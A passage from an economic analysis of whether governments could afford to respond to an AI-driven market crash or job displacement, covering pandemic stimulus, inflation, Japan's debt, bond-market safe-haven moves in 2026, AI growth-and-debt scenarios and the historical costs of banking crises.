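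The pandemic responses were larger and more direct. By the IMF's count in autumn 2021, extra spending and tax relief came to about 25% of GDP in the United States, 19% in Britain, 17% in Japan and 15% in Germany. Loans, guarantees and share purchases added only about 2% of GDP in the United States but 28% in both Japan and Germany, so comparing countries by the combined totals would be badly misleading. The American government sent cheques to households and raised unemployment benefit, while Britain and Germany paid firms to keep idle workers on their payrolls.

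Yields fell in both crises. The ten-year US yield dropped from nearly 4% to just above 2% in the last months of 2008. Furman (2017) recalls that economists then had little more than judgment and intuition for predicting whether stimulus would raise interest rates enough to be self-defeating. Alan Auerbach and Yuriy Gorodnichenko later found little sign of this in rich countries whose economies were weak.

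But some of the lenders were public. The IMF notes that central banks and other domestic public bodies have absorbed much of the growth in world debt since 2010. The record shows that these states could pay with help from their central banks, but it is unknown how cheaply private lenders alone would have financed them.

### Inflation as the limit

In 1943 the economist Abba Lerner proposed an approach he called functional finance, in which governments judge taxes, spending and borrowing only by their effects on the economy, not by whether the budget balances. Under this approach, the state should spend more or tax less when too little spending in the economy leaves people out of work, and do the opposite when total spending pushes up prices.

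Modern monetary theory (MMT) builds on Lerner's idea. Its supporters argue that a government with its own currency creates money when it spends, so it does not need to collect taxes or sell bonds first. In their view, taxes reduce private spending and make room for the state's purchases, and bonds help the central bank steer interest rates. They also argue that such a government can default only by choice, and that the supply of workers, materials and equipment limits its spending.

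Many economists accept that a state borrowing in its own currency need not default, but doubt that it could rely on taxes to control inflation. Any legislature would find it difficult to raise taxes quickly when prices rise. If the central bank raises interest rates instead, the government's interest bill also rises. If the bank holds rates down to protect the budget, the result is what economists call fiscal dominance.

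People can support a large backstop without settling this dispute. *Reconsideration of Fiscal Policy*, a response to Furman and Summers from the American research institute INET, agreed that the United States could afford large emergency programmes. It dismissed Furman and Summers's economics as "a mess" and said the conclusion did not need it.

Inflation in 2021–23 tested both the theory and the method. It peaked at about 9% in the United States, 11% in Britain and the euro area, and 4% in Japan. Broken supply chains and expensive energy caused much of it, which is why the euro area suffered as badly as the United States even though its earlier deficits were much smaller. American stimulus also contributed by adding to demand. Blanchard and Summers had warned in early 2021 that President Biden's $1.9 trillion relief plan was too large for the economy's remaining spare capacity.

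In the pandemic, the limit on borrowing was inflation, as this view predicts. No large state failed to sell its bonds, but households faced higher prices and bondholders' savings lost value. The US debt ratio fell by more than 13 points between 2020 and 2022, partly because of inflation. Governments mostly left central banks to cool demand, as critics of MMT had expected. Few raised taxes for that purpose, and several cut fuel taxes.

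A crash would probably lower inflation, so governments could spend more before reaching this limit. The effect of a displacement shock on prices is less clear.

### Japan

Japan is the usual example of how much a state can borrow in its own currency. Its gross debt was 206.5% of GDP in 2025, but its net debt, which subtracts the loans, bonds and similar assets the government owns, was 136.5%. Net debt was 96.7% of GDP in the United States, 27 percentage points below gross debt, and 93.8% in Britain, only 8.5 points below.

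For decades Japan borrowed at very low rates because prices barely rose, domestic savers held most of the bonds, and the central bank eventually owned about half of them. When inflation returned, GDP in yen grew quickly, and gross debt fell by 21 percentage points of GDP between 2022 and 2025. The deficit in 2025 was only 1.1% of GDP.

Inflation also ended cheap borrowing. According to *Why Japan is leading the global bond selloff* (Pesek, 2026), Japan was at the centre of a worldwide fall in bond prices in August 2026. If the average rate on Japanese debt rose from about 1% to the current ten-year yield of 2.6%, the annual interest bill would eventually grow by 3.3% of GDP, or by 2.2% if the government's own assets earned correspondingly more. Japan shows that a state can carry a debt of 200% of GDP for a long time when inflation is near zero, but it is much weaker evidence of how much more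 a state with that much debt could borrow when inflation is higher.

### The flight to safety

When share prices collapse, pension funds, banks and other investors look for assets that will keep their value and that they can sell at any time. Few markets can absorb so much money, and the largest by far is the nearly $32 trillion market for US government bonds, called Treasuries. As investors buy these bonds, their prices rise and their yields fall. This "flight to safety" makes borrowing cheaper for large, trusted states when they need to borrow more.

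Lower yields save money on refinanced debt as well as on new borrowing. If a government has debt of 120% of GDP, 30% of which falls due within a year, and runs a crisis deficit of 10% of GDP, it has to sell bonds worth 46% of GDP that year. A half-point drop in yields would save it about 0.23% of GDP a year. That is small compared with the deficit. The greater benefit is that when buyers are willing, the government is unlikely to lose access to bond markets.

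The flight to safety failed in April 2025. After President Trump announced high tariffs, share prices fell, and Treasury yields fell too at first. Within about a week, the ten-year yield had climbed from around 4% to around 4.5%, and the dollar had weakened. Trump suspended most of the new tariffs on 9 April. Investors were worried about American policy, which also threatened to raise prices. An AI crash would start with private companies, as the 2008 crisis did, so investors would have less reason to avoid Treasuries.

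The fall in AI shares from October 2026 was a closer test. On 15 October the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points despite two bad inflation reports, according to Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026). A week later the Nasdaq lost 2.6% and the yield fell by 0.19 points to 4.95%, its biggest daily move since March 2023, according to MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026). Fund managers quoted there also attributed the fall in yields to the Middle East, France's problems and investors who had bet on higher yields.

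Later moves were smaller and harder to interpret. On 3 December, fears that AI would break the security of cryptocurrencies pushed the US ten-year yield as low as 5.01% and lowered German yields too, according to 金融界's *AI安全恐慌重创风险资产 债券、美元、贵金属走强* (2026) ("AI security panic hits risky assets; bonds, dollar and precious metals gain"). But the US yield was back at 5.08% by the close. It fell to 5.02% the next day as the Nasdaq lost 2.4%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) attributes the fall in the yield to demand for safety, while AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) attributes it to a weak jobs report.

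In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Robin Brooks (2026), an economist who expects trouble from American deficits, examines bond yields in the week of the severe sell-off on 5 November. Two-year and ten-year yields fell, but the market-implied rate for ten-year borrowing starting ten years later did not. Brooks takes this as proof that investors demand extra interest because of public debt, and that the AI boom did not cause the rise in long-term yields. One week is weak evidence, especially when it included midterm elections and a strong jobs report. The IMF has a similar worry on independent grounds, because it finds that the growing supply of Treasuries is reducing the premium that investors used to pay for their safety.

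Japanese bonds behaved similarly. The ten-year yield fell from nearly 2.9% in mid-November to about 2.6% by the end of the month, but 40-year yields fell much less because investors were wary of how many bonds the government would sell, according to *JGB 10-Year Yields Slip Toward 2.6% as 40-Year Yields Lag* (Gehrke, 2026). The two cases suggest that investors in a crash would still lend readily for up to ten years but would want higher interest rates on longer loans, which would tempt governments to borrow for even shorter terms.

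From 14 October to 4 December the ten-year US yield fell by less than 0.2 percentage points, from about 5.19% to 5.02%. In late 2008 it fell about ten times as far, but that crisis was much deeper and the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, was cutting its rate almost to zero. In December 2026 investors saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate within days. They were buying government bonds for safety, but inflation was keeping the government's borrowing costs high.

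## The view that growth from AI will pay for the response

People who hold this view expect AI to make economies grow so much that governments can pay for the response without raising tax rates or cutting other spending. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told G20 officials in 2026 that the only way out of the world's debts was to grow out of them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* Elon Musk has called AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis", as Pringle (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*.

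Growth shrinks existing debt relative to GDP and raises tax revenue even if tax rates stay the same. Reason (2026) calculates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, about what the United States gained in the technology boom of 1995–2005, would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and by $834 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, in 2036. If a crisis added 16% of GDP to the debt, interest at 5% would cost 0.8% of GDP a year, less than half of the extra revenue in 2036. But that revenue would cover only about a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit that Reason expects that year even without a crisis.

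The economist Dean Baker argues in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (2026) that current share prices make sense only if very rapid growth is coming. If productivity grows by 2.5% a year instead of the 1.5% the CBO projects, GDP in 2036 will be about $4 trillion larger. A government that kept its annual deficit at $2 trillion for a decade, instead of cutting it to $1 trillion, would then pay an extra $350 billion to $400 billion a year in interest, which Baker considers a small burden for a country that much richer.

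But most of the $4 trillion would belong to households and firms. The federal government collects roughly a sixth of GDP, so it would receive about $670 billion. That would cover the extra interest, unless the boom also raised interest rates. A one-percentage-point rise in rates on the $32 trillion the government already owes the public would eventually cost another $320 billion a year.

Some of the growth from AI may already have started. US output per hour has risen by 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% a year in 2013–19. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds little evidence in the pattern across industries that technology is the cause. By contrast, a June 2026 study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, cited by Pringle, infers from revenue and employment that AI is adding 1.8% to labour productivity this year.

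### Four scenarios over thirty years

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner use four scenarios to estimate how faster growth would affect US federal debt if Congress changed nothing. The CBO already assumes AI will raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, and the scenarios add to that. They use total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

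| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Effect on jobs | Who receives the extra income | Extra GDP after 10 and 30 years | Cut in debt after 30 years (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 5%, 16% | 39 |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 5%, 16% | 49 |
| Job turnover | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, labour force participation down 1 point | The richest fifth | 5%, 16% | 49 |
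| Capital takes all | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 9%, 35% | 49 |

Federal debt in 2056 would be 136% of GDP under shared growth and 126% under the other three scenarios, compared with the CBO's projection of 175%. Debt still rises in all four scenarios, but AI slows the increase.

### Why spending matters more than revenue

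In the shared-growth scenario, tax revenue rises roughly in line with GDP. Its share of GDP is only 0.14 percentage points higher after 30 years, because higher incomes push some people into higher tax brackets. That extra revenue accounts for 2 of the 39 points. Another 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to GDP, after allowing for higher interest on it. The remaining 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy.

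Several rules and assumptions produce this lag. Social Security ties a new retiree's pension to wages but afterwards raises it only with prices, so faster growth doesn't increase the pensions of people who have already retired. The CBO assumes that faster growth doesn't change spending on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, for the first ten years. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, has fewer members when fewer people are poor. The budgets that Congress sets each year, including those for defence and transport, rise only with inflation for a decade, and with faster growth they fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

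Reason's $834 billion and this tiny gain in revenue are therefore compatible. The government would collect the extra dollars, but they would reduce the deficit only if it did not spend more as the country got richer. Dynan and colleagues doubt that it would limit its spending, because defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades and other annually set budgets have shown none for six. They conclude that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". If all spending apart from interest kept pace with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain. Current law would automatically limit the growth of existing pensions, so the saving is probably between 9 and 39 points.

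The effect on debt also depends on interest rates. Dynan and colleagues follow the CBO in assuming that rates rise by about as much as productivity growth. If rates did not rise at all, debt would be another 12 points lower after 30 years. AI could keep rates from rising by attracting foreign savings to the United States, but heavy investment in computing and energy would push them up. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the Trump administration expects the deficit to halve within ten years partly because it assumes lower interest rates. The piece argues that a productivity boom would raise them.

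### Why doubling growth does not double the saving

Greater inequality helps the budget at first because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households. If the richest fifth receive all the extra income, debt falls by 49 points instead of 39.

In the capital-takes-all scenario growth is twice as strong, yet the saving is still 49 points, because Dynan and colleagues assume that the new income bears a tax rate of only 15%. They build this rate in steps:

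- The CBO estimates that new investments which earn just enough to justify their funding bear tax of about 6% on equipment and 21% on buildings. Dynan and colleagues use 10% as a rough average.
- Existing assets and unusually high profits bear more. The company pays 21% on its profit, and the shareholder pays capital gains tax on what is left. Shareholders can delay that tax for years or avoid it by leaving shares to their heirs, so Dynan and colleagues set it at 9%, about a third of the 25.9% rate. The combined rate is 1 − (0.79 × 0.91), or 28%.
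- Half of the new income comes from each source, which gives an average of 19%.
- An allowance for tax evasion lowers this to 15%.

The effect on debt is large because the new income becomes a large part of the economy. After 30 years GDP is 35% higher, so the extra income is about a quarter of GDP. Taxing that quarter at 15% instead of 25.9% costs the government around 2.8% of GDP a year by then. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains with owners of capital, the 25.9% rate would apply and debt would be 94 points lower, at about 81% of GDP, which is below today's level.

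The 15% rate is much less certain than the arithmetic around it, because both the equal split between the two kinds of income and the allowance for evasion are assumptions. Interpolating between the two results gives a debt reduction of about 65 points of GDP at a 19% rate, so the evasion allowance alone accounts for about 16 points. Congress could also raise taxes on capital, one of the policy responses that Dynan and colleagues discuss.

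None of the scenarios includes the cost of a new response. In the job-turnover scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time. Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up the lost output, and they leave out the extra benefits that unemployed people would claim. So the 49 points are what a government might have available before it spends anything on a response. The ten years of extra deficits in the earlier example would use up 30 of those points.

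### What an AI boom would take back

A second American model shows a larger gain over a shorter period. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% within ten years. That would save $2.2 trillion in 2036, as Bove (2026) reports in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. But Harris and colleagues also find five ways a boom caused by AI could differ from an ordinary one, which together could erase more than half of the gain.

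If AI improves diagnosis and treatment, people will live longer and draw pensions and Medicare for more years. In a highly disruptive scenario, the United States would have 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036. AI could reduce administrative costs, which make up a quarter of the cost of health programmes, but total spending would fall only if the saving exceeded the cost of covering more people.

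A shift of income from wages to profits would lower the average tax rate, as it does in the capital-takes-all scenario. Individual income taxes have provided 52% of federal revenue so far this fiscal year, and corporate taxes about 6%. Some workers would also leave the labour force. Harris and colleagues project up to 6 million fewer people in work by 2036, a loss about as large as the pandemic's but probably permanent. These people would stop paying payroll tax, and many would claim food assistance or disability benefits.

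The last two effects are higher interest rates and an international arms race in AI. Interest rates rise because building data centres and making chips absorbs savings. Bove puts the extra interest at about $60 billion a year by 2036 and the extra defence spending at more than $350 billion over the decade. Both are small compared with a loss of over $1.1 trillion a year, so ageing, the tax base and the labour force must account for most of it. The interest figure may be too low. It is less than 0.2% of the debt the public holds today, and a rise of half a percentage point in the average rate on that debt would cost $160 billion a year.

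According to Pringle, the five effects cancel between half and two thirds of the improvement, which would leave a deficit of 4% to 4.7% of GDP. With debt at 100% of GDP and the economy growing by 5% a year in money terms, a deficit of about 4.8% would keep the debt ratio steady. So AI could still stop US debt from rising relative to GDP. The same happens in the Yale Budget Lab's most optimistic scenario, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). A steady ratio would be a great improvement on the CBO's projection, but it would not restore the room to borrow that the United States had before 2008.

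Reuters' *Analysis-AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* (2026) reports estimates from economists that are no more hopeful. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects its members' debt to rise from 110% of output to roughly 150% by 2036. A productivity surge that also created jobs would lower the 2036 figure by 10 percentage points. OECD research finds that AI could raise productivity in Britain as much as in the United States, but only half as much in Italy and Japan.

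Kevin Khang of the asset manager Vanguard thinks AI will most likely raise US growth to an average of 3% a year until 2040, but that debt will still reach about 120% of output by the late 2030s. Idanna Appio, a fund manager at First Eagle and former New York Federal Reserve economist, welcomes the help from productivity but says "our fiscal problems are well beyond what productivity can fix". Appio expects lower immigration to cancel the gain from productivity by reducing the number of workers.

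Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to have only a tiny effect on US debt in ten years. He points out that Social Security benefits for new claimants follow average wages, and that the government must pay its own staff more when private wages rise. His point is similar to Dynan and colleagues' doubt about the 30 points that come from slower spending. If AI raises everyone's wages, the government's costs rise along with its revenue, while without that wage growth both costs and revenue from taxes on wages stay lower.

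### Growth that arrives after the shock

All these estimates describe smooth paths over ten to thirty years, with no crisis year. Dynan and colleagues state that they do not deal with AI's immediate effects, so their results cannot show that a government would have money available when a shock strikes.

The gains also build up slowly. In the shared-growth scenario, GDP is 5% higher after ten years, so after three it would be about 1.5% higher. The CBO expects federal debt to reach 108% of GDP in 2030, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*. An economy 1.5% larger would reduce that ratio by 1.6 points, and the faster growth of the capital-takes-all scenario would reduce it by less than 3 points. By comparison, the crisis year in the earlier example left debt 13 points higher than a normal year would have.

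Earlier technologies took a long time to raise productivity. Wolfers (2026) notes in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that the personal computer took about twenty years to produce general gains, because firms first had to reorganise how people worked. Klement (2026) reports in *From AI productivity to lower debt?* that a study by the German development bank KfW found similar delays for steam and electricity. AI may well spread much faster, but even a five-year delay could be too long for a government that has to respond to a crash next year.

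This history is less relevant to a displacement shock. If firms quickly replace workers with AI, output per worker rises at once because fewer people are producing the same amount. But the debt ratio depends on total output, which grows only if firms produce more or the displaced workers find other work. A country could therefore have high productivity and a weak tax base.

How much growth would be enough is also disputed. Wolfers (2026) says in *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?* that the United States would need to grow by roughly 6% a year after inflation to make its debt sustainable under current budgets. That figure is consistent with a primary deficit of a little under 3% of GDP and a real interest rate of about 3%, the current rate on new ten-year bonds. At the lower average rate on existing debt, growth of about 4% would be enough for now, though most economists would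 be very pleased with 3%.

Some technologists expect the economy to grow by 10% a year for a decade, and others expect 50%. If they are right, growth would easily pay for the response. With real growth of 10%, inflation of 2% and an average interest rate of 4%, a debt of 100% of GDP would fall by about 7 percentage points a year, before counting the primary balance. Even if market rates rose as fast as growth, the government would benefit for some years from old bonds with low fixed rates. Wolfers does not rule out such a boom but would bet a million dollars, at even odds, against growth averaging 6% a year over the next decade.

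### Borrowing against growth that has not happened yet

Optimists can reply that a government can borrow the money when the shock strikes if lenders believe it will have the money later, much as a bank lends to a medical student based on a future salary. In the earlier example, a crisis raised debt from 100% to 116% of GDP. If the economy ended up 16% larger, as in the shared-growth scenario, that growth alone would bring the ratio back to 100%, although it would take 30 years.

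Another argument is that if AI will make future generations much richer, it could be fair to give some of that wealth in advance to people who lose their jobs today. Dynan and colleagues examine this idea using a standard model in which a planner divides consumption between generations. The planner might let people consume more now, but might also want them to save more because investment would earn a higher return. Households whose shares have risen may already be spending some of the expected gains. Dynan and colleagues conclude that the model gives no clear guidance on whether federal deficits should be larger or smaller.

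The promise of growth would be most convincing to lenders in a displacement shock, when they can see output rising and the main doubt is how much of it the government can tax. In a crash caused by disappointment with AI, share prices fall and the expected growth disappears. Khang thinks US debt would reach 180% of output in that case, 60 percentage points more than if AI succeeds, partly because nervous investors would push up borrowing costs. Christian Keller, head of economics research at Barclays, told Reuters that in a recession the "AI boom may not come quick enough before the market gets nervous".

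Baker argues that debt would not be a great worry in a bust either, because interest rates would also fall as the Federal Reserve tried to revive the economy. This argument depends on the same fall in rates as the view that states borrowing in their own currency can still pay, not on growth from AI. Baker also considers only a bubble that bursts or a boom that justifies today's share prices, and leaves out the case in which AI succeeds but its investors lose money.

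Something like this happened after the technology boom of the 1990s. Share prices began to collapse in 2000, but according to Reason, productivity growth stayed above its long-run trend until 2005, so lenders who had trusted the technology were right. But Bove reports that the boom had raised annual tax revenue by 2.2% of GDP, mostly through taxes on capital gains, and that this increase disappeared within a decade.

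## What past crises cost governments and whether high debt held them back

Economists have collected records of hundreds of financial crises, including what governments spent, how much debt they took on and how badly their economies suffered. These records can also be used to compare governments that entered a crisis with high debt to those that did not.

### The records and what each can show

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's *This Time Is Different* (2009) covers 66 countries and up to eight centuries. They date a banking crisis from bank runs that lead to closures, mergers or state takeovers. If there are no runs, they date it from the first large bank failure or rescue in a series. The long record shows how regularly crises recur and how public debt behaves afterwards, but it records only whether a crisis happened, not how severe it was.

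Andrew Metrick and Paul Schmelzing list 1,886 banking interventions by the authorities in 138 countries since 1257, many of them outside recognised crises. Over the centuries governments moved from emergency loans and temporary bank closures towards buying bank shares and guaranteeing bank debts, which puts more public money at risk.

Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor have annual figures for private credit, public debt and output in 17 advanced economies since 1870. They count an event as a crisis when runs or heavy losses lead to bankruptcies, forced mergers or public intervention in the banking system. Their data are best suited to studying what preceded a crisis and how long the slump lasted.

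The fullest record of costs comes from two economists at the European Central Bank and the IMF. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, count 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including a few borderline cases. A crisis qualifies if banks are in serious distress and the authorities take at least three of six measures:

- freezing deposits or temporarily closing banks
- nationalising important banks
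- spending at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks
- lending banks at least 5% of their deposits and foreign liabilities
- guaranteeing bank debts on a large scale
- buying assets worth at least 5% of GDP

Very large losses qualify on their own.

This definition tends to exclude emergencies that governments contained early with backstops, so the crises it counts are worse than the average emergency. In March 2023 the Swiss central bank lent Credit Suisse 168 billion francs, about a fifth of Swiss GDP. The episode does not count because the loan was 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just under the threshold, and the state spent nothing on restructuring. The failures of three American regional banks that spring do not count either.

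In *Why Some Times Are Different*, Romer and Romer (2017) grade financial distress from 0 to 15 rather than classifying each year as a crisis or not. They base the scores on reports that OECD analysts wrote twice a year from 1967 to 2012 about 24 advanced economies, looking for signs that banks were finding it harder or more expensive to lend. A score of 7 marks the start of a "moderate crisis", roughly what other researchers call a systemic crisis. The scale lets researchers compare countries that were hit equally hard. *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises* (Romer and Romer, 2019) extends the scores to 30 countries and to 2017.

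### The rescue bill and the rise in debt

The table gives median costs as a percentage of GDP. The net figures and the older gross figures come from *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018), and the rest come from the 2026 edition.

| | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gross rescue cost, crises of 1970–2025 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Gross rescue cost, crises of 1970–2017 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
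| Net rescue cost, crises of 1970–2017 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Output lost over four years, crises of 1970–2025 | 31.8 | 10.8 |

Gross costs in the worst crises reached roughly 40% of GDP in high-income countries and 60% in poorer ones. High-income countries seem to have recovered about half of what they spent and poorer countries very little, although data on recoveries exist for only some crises.

Iceland shows how far gross and net figures can differ. After its three main banks failed in 2008, the IMF expected government debt to jump from 29% of GDP to 109% within two years. Laeven and Valencia put the eventual net cost at 3.3% of GDP, without counting the bank shares that the state still owned. IMF staff concluded that the government had made a profit of 9% of GDP, and their estimate differs mainly because they counted those shares.

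These figures also exclude losses that governments did not cover. Lebanon's banking system lost about $70 billion after 2019, more than three times the country's annual output, but Laeven and Valencia have no figure for the state's direct cost. If a government cannot afford a rescue, depositors bear the losses, and the government's recorded cost may be small.

The output figures add up four years of shortfalls from the earlier trend, so a loss of 32% of GDP means output averaged about 8% below trend over those years. Other shocks at the time contributed to this loss, and a boom before the crisis can make the trend too high.

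After a banking crisis, public debt usually rises by much more than the cost of rescuing banks. According to *The fiscal costs of systemic banking crises*, the median increase was more than 14% of GDP over four years. It was about 24% in the most recent wave of crises the paper covers, and above 40% in the 11 costliest cases. Reinhart and Rogoff found that lost tax revenue accounts for a large part of the increase.

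A rough calculation for a rich country shows why. Romer and Romer assume that each 1% of lost output worsens the budget by 0.4% of GDP, through lower taxes and automatic stabilisers. Output losses totalling 32% of GDP over four years would then add about 13 points to the debt ratio. If debt was 60% of GDP before the crisis, output 8% below trend would add another 5 points because the same debt is divided by a smaller GDP. A rescue at the median gross cost would add 7 more, for a total of 25 points. That is close to the 24% in the recent wave, though the figures come from different samples and the calculation leaves out deliberate stimulus.

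Debt has risen less after crises in poorer countries, even though rescues cost more there. Laeven and Valencia attribute this partly to smaller output losses and partly to a lack of policy options. In the median high-income country, the primary balance worsened sharply after a crisis and short-term interest rates fell from about 5% to almost zero. In the median low- or middle-income country, the primary balance improved and interest rates rose, because governments could not borrow enough and central banks had to defend the currency. A small rise in debt can therefore mean that the government was unable to respond.

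### How much room to respond was worth

Romer and Romer tested whether countries with more room to respond had milder slumps. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each half-year up to five years after the distress:

output = β × distress + δ × (distress × room) + other influences

The other influences include each country's normal growth, conditions common to all countries, and recent output and distress. If δ is positive, the same amount of distress does less harm in a country with more room. They measured room before the distress began because governments usually do more in worse slumps, which could make an active response look harmful.

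They counted a country as having monetary space if its central bank's interest rate was above 1.25%. They measured fiscal space by gross public debt, and compared a country with debt of about 27% of GDP with one at about 96%. These levels are one standard deviation below and above the average of 61%.

| Largest fall in output after distress of 7 | With room | Without room |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary space only | 3.0% | 9.5% |
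| Fiscal space only | 1.4% | 8.1% |
| Both | less than 1% | almost 10% |

The first two rows each cover one kind of room. When Romer and Romer included both, fiscal space accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the best and worst cases at most horizons, though that share varies with the sample and definitions.

Norway and Japan were at opposite extremes in how much room they had to respond to a crisis. When Norway's banks failed in 1991, its interest rate was close to 10% and the state's financial assets exceeded its debts. The government paid for an expensive rescue, and output later rose more than 12% above what the researchers' basic model predicted. In 1997, Japan had one of the highest debt ratios in the world and an interest rate that could hardly fall further. Its government responded weakly, and the economy stagnated.

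Jordà, Schularick and Taylor reached a similar result using data that cover a longer period. Financial crises tended to follow booms in private credit rather than high public debt. But when a credit boom ended in a crisis, countries with high public debt had deeper and longer slumps. Many of the crises they studied happened long before 1980, when the figures behind the Romers' estimates begin, so the finding does not depend only on the euro area's troubles after 2008.

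### Did lenders force governments to hold back?

The 2019 paper looks at how governments responded. Romer and Romer adjust the budget balance for changes in output to separate deliberate policy from the automatic effects of a slump. If output falls by 5%, they expect the balance to worsen by 2% of GDP without any new decision, and they count only changes beyond that as deliberate policy.

After a financial crisis with a distress score of 7, countries with debt near 25% of GDP loosened their budgets by 2% to 3% of GDP, while countries with debt near 95% tightened theirs by more than 3% during a slump. South Korea and the United States were exceptions. South Korea had debt of only about 10% of GDP but tightened at first after 1997 because it needed an IMF loan. The United States responded strongly after 2007 despite fairly high debt.

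High-debt governments might have tightened their budgets because lenders forced them to, or because they believed they should. Romer and Romer first tested this statistically. If debt matters only because it makes lenders nervous, the debt ratio should stop predicting a government's response once the calculation includes direct signs of nervousness. They used four signs, all from before the distress: the cost of insuring against default, the long-term bond interest rate, the Standard & Poor's credit rating, and whether the country was already in an IMF programme.

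Lenders did affect how governments responded. Countries in an IMF programme tightened their budgets by up to 6% of GDP more than others, and countries with better credit ratings responded more generously. But controlling for three of the four measures together (all except the cost of default insurance) reduced the estimated effect of debt by only about 20%.

That figure probably understates the role of lenders. In comments published with the paper, Olivier Blanchard described a hypothetical case in which governments care only about lenders and lenders care only about debt. If the measure of lenders' attitudes were worthless, the calculation would attribute the whole effect to debt and none to lenders. Ratings and interest rates from before a crisis also don't capture cases where a government holds back because it expects lenders to punish a larger deficit. David Romer replied that the debt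 ratio is also an imperfect measure of what worries policymakers, which biases the result in the opposite direction.

The second test avoids some of these problems. Romer and Romer studied 22 episodes in which distress reached 7. For each one, they read nine reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit, a subscription service for investors, wrote between half a year before the episode began and four years after. They noted why each government loosened or tightened its budget.

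In 20 of the 22 episodes, the government loosened its overall budget at least briefly, usually early on. In 19 of those 20, it did so partly to rescue the financial system. The two governments that did not loosen overall, Mexico and Hungary, also supported their banks while tightening elsewhere. The reports contain no case in which debt limited a financial rescue. Ordinary stimulus was a motive in only 14 episodes.

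Governments turned to austerity in 19 of the 22 episodes, usually a year or two after the crisis began. The reports cite trouble with lenders in 14 of these cases, the beliefs of the country's own policymakers in 13, European Union rules in 11 and the conditions of a bailout in 8. Most cases had more than one cause. In roughly half the cases, policymakers' beliefs seem to have mattered more than access to lenders.

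Spain and Italy tightened their budgets after 2008 mainly because of pressure from lenders. The British government elected in 2010 planned to tighten by £113 billion a year, or 6.5% of GDP, to keep the markets' confidence, although British bonds were among the strongest in the industrialised world that year. Austria also tightened substantially, without any sign of trouble with lenders.

It is hard to separate governments that were forced into austerity from those that chose it, because fear of losing lenders is one reason to choose it. Phillip Swagel, who later became director of the Congressional Budget Office, suggested that cautious governments might have seen a real danger that is missing from the data because they stopped short of the point where lenders would panic. Martin Baily, another economist at the discussion, recalled that many European officials chose austerity simply because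 they did not believe stimulus worked.

IMF officials are therefore right that governments with high debt have done less in past crises. But in a substantial share of cases, those governments could probably have done more, at least for a time, which fits the argument that states can still pay.

### How much weight the finding can bear

The sample has far fewer independent cases than its 30 countries and 38 years suggest. Of the 22 high-distress episodes, 14 were part of the 2008–09 crisis, and seven of those were in euro members, which shared a central bank and budget rules.

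Greece also has a large influence on the results. When Romer and Romer included it, output fell by 8.1% with high debt and 1.4% with low debt. When they left it out, the falls were 5.7% and 2.8%, and the difference was statistically significant only in the early stages. Leaving Greece out of the 2019 results also generally weakens them, but does not change the overall pattern.

High-debt countries often have other weaknesses, such as poor tax collection, fragile banks or dependence on foreign lenders, so they may suffer more after a crisis for reasons that have little to do with their budgets. Valerie Ramey, an economist who commented on the 2019 paper, compared the problem to a doctor who treats only one of two patients with flu. The treated patient becomes much sicker, but perhaps because of age rather than the treatment. The calculations account for differences between countries that stay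 the same over time, but not for those that change.

Jay Shambaugh objected that, in the paper's own chart, higher debt went with greater stress in government bond markets only among euro members. The pattern did not hold for Britain, Japan or the United States, perhaps because they borrow in currencies they can create.

The results do not identify a debt ratio above which governments can no longer respond to a crisis. Romer and Romer's main calculation assumes a straight-line relationship, in which every extra 10 points of debt deepens the fall in output by roughly one percentage point. When they instead used a curve that flattens out at debt of about 130% of GDP, the results were similar, at 8.8% and 0.8%. The data fit both shapes, and few observations come from countries with as much debt as the United States has now.

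It is also unclear whether the absolute level of a government's debt matters or its level relative to other governments, a question Jason Furman raised at the discussion. If lenders mostly compare governments with each other, the worldwide rise in debt since the 2000s has used up less room to borrow than the historical averages suggest.

### What carries over to an AI shock

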